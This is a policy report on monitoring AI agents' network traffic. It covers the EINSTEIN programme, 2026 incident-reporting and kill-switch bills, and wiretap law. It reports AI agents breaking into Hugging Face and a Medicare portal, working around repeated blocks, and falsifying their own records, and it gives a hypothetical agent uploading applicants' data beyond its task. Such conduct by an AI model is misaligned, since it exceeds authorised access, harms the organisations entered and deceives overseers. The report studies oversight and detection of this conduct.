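The circumstances were also unusual. Nearly all the activity took place in training or testing, where companies often switch off safeguards that their customers' agents would have. Hugging Face is also an AI company with its own automated system for sorting alerts, so its quick detection is weak evidence of how quickly a small online shop would detect similar activity.

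The number of known incidents is not a reliable way to compare companies, because it depends partly on how much anyone has searched. OpenAI is responsible for three of the five cases in the table, but it also searched billions of its own runs, and outside investigators looked into it too. A company that has never searched its records could have had more incidents and reported none.

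## How the US government monitors its own network traffic

The US government has monitored traffic between its civilian agencies and the internet since 2003 through a programme known as EINSTEIN, officially the National Cybersecurity Protection System. It is an example of one organisation monitoring traffic for many others. It is authorised by statute, and private firms do part of the work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built it, and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now oversees it. *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes how EINSTEIN works and how well it had performed by then.

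### From recording traffic to blocking it

The first version, EINSTEIN 1, collects flow records from sensors at agencies' internet connections. These records contain only metadata, like the lines in the shop's firewall log.

EINSTEIN 2 followed in 2009 and added alerts for traffic that matches the signature of a known attack, such as a string of code from a particular virus.

EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which dates from 2013, also blocks traffic, and internet providers do the blocking. DHS gives them indicators of malicious activity, such as addresses, domain names and email headers. Some of these are classified, so the providers handle them in secure facilities. DHS originally planned to put government equipment inside the providers' networks and protect every type of traffic, but that would have cost too much to run, so in May 2012 it decided to let the providers manage the blocking. At the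 time of the audit, they could block only malicious emails and DNS lookups, and web content filtering was planned for 2016.

Suppose a federal employee's computer tries to contact an attacker's server. With all three versions in place, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The agency sends the traffic through an approved gateway to the internet. Since 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has pushed agencies to use fewer gateways so that there are fewer places to monitor.
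2. A sensor at the gateway makes a flow record and compares the traffic with the signatures that are switched on.
3. If a signature matches, the system alerts analysts at DHS. In 2016 they belonged to a team called US-CERT.
4. The analysts examine the alert alongside other data and notify the agency if they suspect an attack.
5. If the agency also uses the blocking service, its internet provider may already have stopped the computer from looking up the server's name.

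The alert goes first to DHS, whose analysts can compare it with alerts from other agencies. But the analysts know less than the employee's own agency about what the employee was doing.

### What the statute allows

EINSTEIN ran for twelve years before Congress gave it a specific legal basis in the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015. The main provision, 6 U.S.C. § 663 (*Federal intrusion detection and prevention system*), requires DHS to offer agencies tools to detect cybersecurity risks in traffic "transiting or traveling to or from an agency information system" and to block or alter the dangerous traffic.

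That wording covers traffic in both directions, so DHS may examine a request that a member of the public or a private company's AI agent sends to an agency's website. It may do so wherever it has access to the traffic, including at an internet provider.

The statute lets an agency head disclose the traffic to DHS, or to a private firm helping DHS, even if another law would forbid it. DHS may hire firms to install, operate and maintain the equipment. Later sections cover the limits on how DHS may use the data, the conditions on those firms and the bar on suing them. DHS must also ensure that people who use an agency's systems have been notified that DHS may access their communications. The provision doesn't mention notice to outsiders who write to the agency.

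A companion provision requires each agency to apply the system to all information that passes between its own systems and anyone else's. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. The requirement covers systems that an agency owns or operates, and agencies may choose to extend the monitoring to others. An AI agent running on an outside supplier's computers might therefore fall outside the requirement, depending on who operates those computers.

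### Whether the authority is in force

Congress has moved the authority's expiry date several times. The original clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination* (2021), set it at seven years after 18 December 2015. Later versions moved it to 30 September 2023 and eventually to 30 September 2026. The authority has lapsed between extensions. PYMNTS reported that it expired at the end of January 2026 and that this was not the first lapse.

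It is in force through 11 December 2026. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a temporary funding bill extended it, and IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that President Trump signed the bill on 2 September. On 1 December Congress was still negotiating the next funding bill, which was the most likely way to extend it again.

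If the statute lapsed, the sensors could keep running, because EINSTEIN operated for years without it. But an agency head could no longer rely on the statute to override other laws when handing over traffic. The private firms would also lose their protection from lawsuits for any later help, since the U.S. Code's *Termination* clause preserves it only for help they gave while the authority was in force. Anyone designing a similar scheme for AI agents would probably want a more stable legal basis, especially if it relied on contractors.

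### What the auditors found

GAO studied EINSTEIN between June 2014 and January 2016. DHS had spent over $1.2 billion on it through fiscal year 2014 and expected to spend a total of about $5.7 billion through 2018.

| Measure | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| Sensors across government networks | 228 |
| Signatures | Over 9,000, of which about 2,300 were in use at any time |
| Known weaknesses in five common desktop applications that signatures covered at least partly | 29 of 489, or about 6% |
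| Sophisticated attackers or campaigns that signatures covered | 8 of 12 reasonably well, 4 partly |
| Agencies sending at least some traffic past the sensors | 23 of 23 |
| Agencies receiving the blocking service | 5 of 23 |

The 6% figure is less damning than it looks, because it counts published software weaknesses for which EINSTEIN had a signature and doesn't measure what share of real attacks the system missed. Coverage ranged from 1.2% of the weaknesses in one application to 80% in another. Officials told GAO that EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign governments' hackers and that agencies' own security tools should handle common weaknesses. The result for the 12 sophisticated threats partly supports them, although GAO pointed out that EINSTEIN didn't fully cover those either.

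GAO's stronger criticism is that EINSTEIN relied entirely on signatures, while NIST recommends combining them with methods that look for departures from normal behaviour. Many agencies already had commercial tools that matched signatures, often with more signatures than EINSTEIN had, so EINSTEIN might add little to their protection. Smaller agencies without good tools depended on it more. DHS couldn't tailor the signatures to either group because its software required the same set at every sensor.

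The system also had gaps in coverage. DHS had no signatures for some types of traffic, partly because agencies hadn't told it what their networks carried. Agencies were responsible for routing their traffic past the sensors, but some of it went by other routes, and DHS had never given them guidance on routing. DHS also hadn't defined what EINSTEIN would need to find malicious software inside an agency's network, or threats passing in and out of cloud services.

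Even a correct alert might not reach the agency it was meant for. GAO compared records at DHS and five agencies and found that they sometimes conflicted on whether DHS had sent a notification or the agency had received it. Agencies had mixed views of how useful the notifications were, and DHS didn't always ask for their feedback. DHS's performance measures didn't cover the accuracy of detection, so it couldn't describe the system's value.

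Jeh Johnson, then the Homeland Security secretary, defended the programme, saying that the first two versions were in place across all civilian agencies and that the system had already helped the government spot attacks (The Washington Times, 2016). He and GAO could both be right, because every agency could have a sensor while much of its traffic bypassed it. DHS accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. In a later audit required by the 2015 law, GAO found that DHS had improved the system but still had work to do.

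### What SolarWinds showed

The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 exposed the main weakness of signature matching. Attackers hid a back door in an update to Orion, a program that many organisations used to manage their networks. Several federal agencies installed the update during routine maintenance. EINSTEIN didn't detect the intrusion, and the security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network.

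EINSTEIN had no signature for the back door because no one had yet written one. The back door arrived in an update from a trusted supplier, and its messages imitated Orion's ordinary traffic. US-CERT officials had told GAO years earlier that they could not identify attacks on previously unknown weaknesses until someone announced them.

Signatures and flow records become much more useful after the first victim of an attack has found it some other way. Analysts can then write a signature to catch the same attack elsewhere and search old flow records for connections to the attacker's servers.

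### Newer systems and the 2026 logging memo

Other tools now supplement EINSTEIN's monitoring at the gateway. DHS's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme puts tools inside agencies' networks to search for known weaknesses and show them on a dashboard. A section of the law summarised by PolicyRisk requires DHS to include advanced network security tools in that programme and to track how quickly agencies detect and respond to intrusions. CISA also offers agencies a DNS resolver that blocks lookups of known malicious names. In 2023, CISA set out plans for the Cyber Analytics and Data System, a new platform to take over much of EINSTEIN's analysis.

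Memorandum M-26-14, issued by the White House budget office on 22 May 2026 (White House, *Memoranda 2026*, 2026), replaced a 2021 policy on the logs agencies must keep themselves. Under the new policy, agencies must monitor events continuously and keep records good enough to hunt for intruders and reconstruct an incident afterwards.

According to PubK, which covers government contracting, agencies' logs must capture user identities, network traffic and changes to account privileges, among other things. The rules also cover systems that outside companies operate on an agency's behalf. Agencies must keep the logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. FedScoop describes this as a reduction in the minimum retention period, with more emphasis on searching the logs quickly.

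GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* lists tasks that agencies must be able to perform, including hunting for anomalies, tracing how an attacker got in and measuring how much data an incident affected. A list of tasks like these suits an investigation of an AI agent better than a list of required log types would. Once CISA publishes a logging architecture, agencies will have 90 days to submit a plan and 320 days to reach the third of the policy's five levels, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. GuidePoint and Elastic sell security products to organisations that have to comply.

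In a passage of the memo quoted in Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*, OMB warns that automation and AI help attackers break in, move between systems and stay hidden. An agency's own AI agent could cause similar trouble without an attacker. If the agent worked under an employee's account, a log of users' identities would attribute its actions to the employee. To tell the two apart, the agency would need to give the agent its own account or record its session identifier.

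The retention period looks long enough for the incidents described earlier. The Australian government took about three months to learn of the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took about as long to learn of its own models' break-ins. An agency that learned of a similar incident three months later could still search its logs from the day of the incident.

### What carries over to AI agents

Signatures would catch some agent incidents, because an agent that scans a network or uses a published attack can produce the same traffic as a human attacker. OpenAI's security tools flagged the port sweep by its agents in June. Signatures could also catch an agent that contacts a server already known to host malicious instructions.

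An agent that exceeds its task is much harder to catch this way. Suppose a federal benefits agency asks a coding agent to repair an online form. The agent can't run its test locally, so it logs in to a public code-sharing site with the agency's credentials and uploads a file of applicants' details. The login is valid, the site isn't malicious, the agency's developers use it every day, and encryption hides the file, so EINSTEIN would have no obvious signature to match. Its flow records could still show how the upload compares with the agency's usual traffic, if the agency knew to look.

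A baseline of normal behaviour, which GAO wanted, might help detect the upload if it were large enough, but baselines are less reliable for agents because their tasks change. DHS's analysts also wouldn't have the agent's log, so it makes sense to combine a shared monitor at the gateway with detailed records kept by whoever runs the agent.

EINSTEIN's system for sharing indicators is more promising. When analysts find an attacker's server, they can look for it at every sensor. A similar system shared by AI companies and the organisations their agents contact could have helped in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI each found the same outside account. But agents often use ordinary services. A rule that flagged all traffic to the service hosting that account would also flag traffic from legitimate customers, and a sensor that can't decrypt the traffic can't distinguish between accounts.

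The routing problem also applies to agents, and they make it worse. When an employee's agent runs on its developer's servers, its searches, downloads and uploads never cross the agency's network. To monitor them, the agency would need records from the developer or a contract requiring the agent's traffic to pass through an approved gateway.

Section 663 doesn't cover traffic between private networks. It wouldn't let DHS monitor the shop's traffic to its delivery company or the file-sharing site, even if the shop's agent were breaking into both. DHS could examine the agent's requests only if they were travelling to or from a federal agency's system. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a US civilian agency, the statute would have covered the OpenAI agent's requests to it. EINSTEIN could still have missed those requests if they didn't match any known attack.

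## Laws and bills that would give governments sight of agent activity

Section 663 lets DHS watch traffic to and from federal agencies. It did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because neither company's network belongs to the government. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would give federal officials more information about such events. The European Union and some US states already have laws on the subject.

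These laws and bills would give officials different kinds of information. Some cover live activity, and others cover an organisation's stored logs. Several would require a company to report on an incident afterwards, and a few would let officials inspect its records.

| Measure | What officials would receive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI INSIGHT Act | A live view of agents on federal civilian systems, for the agency concerned | House bill, November 2026 |
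| Stop Rogue AI Act | Inventories and logs of agencies' own agents | House bill, September 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Incident reports; records that show whether a developer complied | House bill, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports; yearly audit reports | House bill, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports; inspection after a shutdown order | House bill, July 2026 |
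| EU AI Act | Stored logs on request; incident reports | Law; most of the relevant duties start in December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws and bills would give a government a continuous feed of the traffic between private companies' agents and the systems they contact. The closest to live monitoring is a bill about agents on the government's own networks.

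### Live monitoring on federal networks

Rep. Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the AI INSIGHT Act on 18 November. It would require federal agencies to identify the AI agents on their networks, monitor them and control their access to systems and data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov reports that Van Epps said agencies would be able to limit each agent to the access its job requires and shut it off if necessary. CISA would give agencies guidance and technical and operational help.

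Under the bill as described, the agency that runs the network monitors it, whereas EINSTEIN's alerts go to DHS first. The bill's arrangement has a clear advantage for AI agents, because the agency knows what it asked the agent to do. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's own staff could see that an agent assigned to repair a form had opened the applicants' file. The arrangement is weaker at detecting an attack on several agencies at once, unless they share their findings with CISA.

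Security companies have described the same gaps to agencies. At an industry event on 2 December, Nitin Pillai of Appgate said that agents often lack their own identities, that organisations see little of what agents do, and that they can't quickly disable a hijacked agent. Gary Barlet of Illumio wanted agencies to enforce limits at the network level and block unlisted connections by default. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* also reports that Appgate is developing an automated kill switch for agents, which gives the company a commercial interest in the problem.

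### Inventories and stored logs

The Stop Rogue AI Act would extend beyond federal networks, but mostly by offering advice. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 3 September that they were introducing it that day, but the press release *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) gives the date as 9 September.

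The bill would give NIST a year after enactment to write standards on four subjects:

- **Inventory.** An organisation would keep a continuous, machine-readable list of every agent on its systems, including those that employees started or that arrived inside other companies' software.
- **Identity.** It would verify who built and who operates each agent, with evidence beyond the vendor's word.
- **Monitoring.** It would watch agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits, and keep tamper-proof logs of their actions.
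- **Control.** It would be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

The identity standard would need more than the signed requests described earlier, which may identify an agent's provider but not its operator. Infoblox, which supports the bill, favours discovery standards built on the domain name system (DNS), and GoDaddy wants open standards for checking an agent's credentials. Both companies would probably benefit from such standards, since Infoblox sells DNS services and GoDaddy sells domain names.

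Tamper-proof logs address a problem that occurred in July, when some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records. But the logs would stay with whoever ran the agent. Sabin notes that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. If the shop sold office supplies to a federal agency, it might have to keep an inventory of its agents, but that inventory would not give the agency the shop's logs.

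The EU AI Act goes further on stored logs by requiring providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them to record events automatically. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and a national authority can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure. The rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that repairs a checkout page.

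An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The Act requires the logs to serve certain purposes, such as identifying risks, but does not require a record of network connections. An investigator might therefore be able to trace an upload in one compliant provider's logs but not in another's.

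### Incident reports

A report is easier for officials to use than a log because someone has already worked out what the records mean, but it is the developer's own account. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. His office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the US has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

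The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sets out how reporting would work:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department decides which models are risky enough to cover.
2. A developer that knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred has seven days to report it, or less if serious harm is imminent or under way.
3. The report describes the event, when the developer found out, any known or suspected cause, and the implications for public safety or national security. The developer sends further reports as it learns more.
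4. If a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce tells congressional leaders within 48 hours.

The broad list of reportable events includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also includes dangerous capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. A monitor could therefore detect a reportable event from an agent's conduct before anyone had measured the damage. The developer would not have to attach traffic records to its report.

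The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also contains a reporting duty, with a 15-day deadline, but for a narrower set of events: interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The duty would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

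The two bills treat tests differently, which matters because nearly all the known agent incidents of 2026 took place in testing or training. Moran's bill excludes behaviour from reporting only if an evaluation was designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but not the hacking of a real company, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under the bill.

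The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during a structured test, and DHS could reply that the test ended when the agents reached live systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses the problems that the attack caused, but the bill's wording leaves that uncertain. A sentence covering tests that affect outside systems would settle the matter.

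A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also send reports to the Commerce Department. It would set up a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The audit reports would go to the Commerce Department, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says the new bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, and that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm.

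States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has passed S.B. 315, the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Auditors may find incidents that a developer has overlooked and therefore not reported.

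The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare statistics portal shows how much these deadlines could matter. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, and assuming that each measure had been in force and covered the incident, a report would have been due on these dates:

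| Measure | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act; RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 19 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act; SB 53; EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | 15 days | 27 August |

Even the longest deadline would have saved two weeks. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access, because the deadlines run only from when the developer finds out.

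Some of these measures also may not have covered the incident. Moran's bill probably would have, since the agent worked around repeated blocks to reach non-public files. OpenAI could argue that the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply because the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal of researching medical spending, though by means nobody had authorised. SB 53 mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, except when a model deceives its developer. The EU's definition requires serious harm, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

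Neither Moran's bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. Commerce could share what it learned from the reports with other US agencies, but Services Australia might still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

### Inspection after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act has the strongest inspection power of these bills, although its main purpose is to make sure that someone can turn a model off. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend one account or pattern of use. After an incident, events would unfold like this:

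1. DHS, acting through CISA's director, determines that a covered incident has occurred. It consults the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first.
2. It orders the company to take action in proportion to the danger, such as suspending an account or shutting down the model.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, tells affected users and operators, and confirms that it has obeyed.
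4. DHS verifies this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. DHS could fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

The inspection in step 4 checks whether the company carried out the order. To find out what the agents had done, DHS would use a separate power to investigate and to subpoena documents and testimony. The bill gives DHS no standing access to developers' servers, so officials could not use the bill to look for incidents the company had missed.

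The duty to preserve telemetry begins only with the order, which could be too late. Telemetry generally means records that a system automatically sends back about its own operation, but the bill doesn't define it or set a minimum period for keeping it. If a developer deletes its network flow logs after 14 days, discovers an incident ten days after it happens, and reports it 15 days after that, the logs of the incident will be gone by the time DHS issues an order. A six-month retention rule like the EU's would fix this, but developers would also have to store more of what customers' agents read and send.

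Moran's bill would give Commerce a simpler power to inspect and obtain any records relevant to whether a developer had complied with the reporting law. Those might include traffic logs if, for example, officials suspected that a developer had known about a break-in for a month without reporting it. On a natural reading of the text, Commerce could not use this power to browse the logs of a developer it had no reason to suspect.

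Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government would learn what a model can do but would not see its traffic. The review might also come too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running its own tests.

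### The case for voluntary standards

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government early access to their models, and states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when companies train and test agents. These include restricting agents to a list of permitted sites, reached through a monitored gateway, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

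One argument for this approach is speed. The practices appeared exactly three months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the agencies can revise them without a vote in Congress. The definitions are likely to need revision. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Actions caused by planted text count as instructed, so the definition excludes them.

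This definition clearly fits only one of the four explanations for the shop's forty-megabyte upload, the one in which the agent exceeded its task unprompted. Someone would have to rule out the engineer's instructions and the package's documentation as the cause before knowing whether the event qualified. That may be acceptable in guidance, but in a law with a 72-hour deadline it would give companies a reason to delay reporting.

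Supporters of standards also expect them to speed the adoption of AI. Mahmood (2026) argues that many institutions, especially in government, are slow to use agents because of legitimate fears that agents will behave unpredictably or that attackers will hijack them. Strong security standards and clear guidance would reduce those fears. Voluntary reporting of AI flaws could also help. A bill described in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST collect such reports in a national database.

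Legal requirements have drawbacks that voluntary schemes avoid. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. They have a commercial interest, but their concern about data is reasonable, because a government that collected agents' logs from every large developer would be an attractive target for thieves.

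### The case for mandatory access

Ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders after METR's investigation, arguing that voluntary self-reporting and companies' internal evaluations are not enough. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, they pointed out that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face for a week. Gottheimer says that outside evaluators can help developers with testing but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

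Some supporters of compulsory rules agree with Mahmood that safety helps business. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the AI Kill Switch Act, says that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster. If so, companies already have a reason to invest in monitoring. The disagreement is over whether that reason is strong enough, and whether companies will share bad news when they could lose customers by doing so. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, which is a different question from whether the government should see agents' logs.

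The incidents of 2026 support a reporting duty more clearly than they support wider access. A legal deadline would have discouraged OpenAI from waiting to tell Australia. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face incident for the first week, and Anthropic apparently left its own records of break-ins unread. A requirement to monitor, or an outside auditor who checks whether anyone reads the logs, would address those failures better.

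A live government feed could in theory catch what a company misses. But the agency receiving it would face the base-rate problem described earlier, without knowing what the agents' users had asked for. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also said that ordinary network monitoring may not capture prompt injection or unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted records of the model's reasoning as well. Including those records in a government feed would make it far more intrusive.

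The workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. The shop's contract could already require the agent's developer to tell the shop within, say, three days if the agent does something unauthorised. But a small shop has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, and a contract wouldn't help third parties such as Hugging Face, whose systems another company's agents entered.

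### What happens to the bills in January

Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it starts from the beginning with a new number. The CISA Securing AI Task Force Act has already lapsed once. AGORA's *CISA Securing AI Task Force Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, marks the May 2024 version as defunct. Two House Democrats reintroduced the bill on 8 October 2026, less than three months before the current Congress ends, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*.

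The bills on agents face the same deadline, and the AI INSIGHT Act was introduced less than seven weeks before it. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Moran's reporting bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). PYMNTS reports that he had kept it separate from broader AI legislation because he thought it would move faster alone.

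LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the same committee. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for the committee stage to take place in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing AI systems.

Congress has passed little on AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent. The next House will have a Democratic majority (Common Dreams, *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*, 2026). That may help bills with Democratic sponsors, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, more than the AI INSIGHT Act, which came from House Republicans. Any of these bills would still need to pass the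 Senate and then get either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

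## When intercepting agent traffic is lawful

All of these laws and bills assume that somebody may lawfully watch the agent. The shop usually may, but its internet provider has less freedom to read the traffic. A government that wants to read messages between two private companies normally needs a court order or the agreement of one of them.

Suppose a customer emails the shop to complain that the checkout page shows no delivery prices. The engineer saves the email in the project folder, the coding agent opens it, and the agent's next model call sends the customer's name, address and complaint to the model's developer. Several organisations could try to read the email in transit, and US law treats them differently.

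### The federal ban and its exceptions

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication or get someone else to do it. Knowingly using or disclosing the contents of an illegally intercepted message is also a crime. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) sets a maximum sentence of five years for most offences, and victims can also sue for damages.

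Intercepting a message means acquiring its contents with a device. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act describe contents as any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". A gateway that decrypts the agent's model call and reads the customer's complaint therefore intercepts the call, and the gateway's operator needs an exception under the Act.

The most useful exception is consent. A party to a communication may intercept it, and so may anyone who has one party's prior consent. The exception does not cover a private person or company that intercepts the communication in order to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue).

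Under another exception, staff at companies that provide communication services may intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to deliver the service or to protect the company's rights or property. A third exception lets investigators intercept the messages of someone who has broken into a computer, if the computer's owner agrees.

### Metadata and stored messages

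Separate federal laws cover metadata and messages in storage.

| What the watcher obtains | Main federal law | Basic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contents in transit | Wiretap Act | Illegal without an exception |
| Addresses and other routing data in transit | Pen register statute | Requires a court order, with broad exceptions for service providers and for users who consent |
| Messages stored by a communication service | Stored Communications Act | The service may look at them; outsiders may not break in, and services open to the public face limits on disclosing them |

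A firewall log of addresses, times and volumes does not normally count as an interception under the Wiretap Act, because in 1986 Congress removed the identity of the parties and the fact that they had communicated from the Act's definition of contents. The Act also lets a service provider record that a communication started or finished, to protect itself or its users from fraud and other abuse.

Some agent traffic is harder to classify as either contents or routing data. The tool names in MCP's new headers resemble routing data, but a name such as "refund_customer" also reveals much of what the message means. The sizes of the encrypted pieces of a model's reply can also reveal its topic. The definition of contents covers "any information" about a message's meaning, so the cautious approach is to treat both as contents.

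Most federal appeals courts apply the Wiretap Act only to messages in transit. The copy of the customer's email in the project folder is no longer in transit, and neither is the agent's session log. The shop would therefore take less legal risk by reading the complaint in its own log than by decrypting it at the gateway. The risk of using AgentSight, the tool described earlier that copies text as it passes through the encryption library, is somewhere between the two because the computer is already sending the message when AgentSight copies it.

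### Who the parties are when software sends the message

The customer's email to the shop and the model call containing her complaint are separate communications. The first ended when the email reached the shop's mailbox, and she isn't a party to the second. The Wiretap Act therefore doesn't require her consent to intercept the model call, although privacy law or the shop's promises to customers may still restrict what the shop does with her email.

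The agent probably can't be a party either. The Act does not define "party", but its definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other organisations. It also covers government "agents", meaning people who act on the government's behalf. On the simplest reading, the coding agent is like an email program and the shop is the sender. The shop could then consent to interception of everything the agent sends, including messages nobody at the shop expected.

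This reading works less well for an agent that runs on its developer's servers. When such an agent visits a website, the developer's model generates the text of the request, and the request comes from the developer's network. Either the shop or the developer could claim to be the sender. That would matter if a security firm had permission from the shop but not from the developer, so the contract between the shop and the developer should settle who can authorise monitoring.

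Consent is also less clear when the agent gives it. A website might show a notice that it records visits and ask the visitor to click "I agree". Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, software can form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A court might reason the same way about consent to interception. But the argument would be weaker if the engineer had told the agent not to accept any terms, or if planted text had told it to click.

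### The operator

A shop that runs an AI agent is a party to the agent's model calls, pricing requests and uploads, so under federal law it may decrypt and read them. It would normally need an engineer's consent to read the messages she sends her doctor from the same computer, because it is not a party to them. Employers often get this consent through a written policy that staff accept when they start work.

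The shop might also use the exception for service providers. The Act defines an electronic communication service as one that lets users send or receive messages, and a business that gives its staff network access arguably provides one. But the exception covers only what is necessary to run the service or protect the shop's rights and property. Searching for stolen customer data would be much easier to defend than reading the engineer's medical correspondence.

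State law can be stricter. About a dozen states, including California, require every party's consent for at least some kinds of communication. In such a state, the shop might need the delivery company's consent to decrypt the pricing requests. The contract that comes with the access key could include it. Getting a Californian customer's consent before a security service scans her email on its way to the shop would be harder. Businesses often rely on a notice in their privacy policy, but courts don't always accept that customers saw it and agreed.

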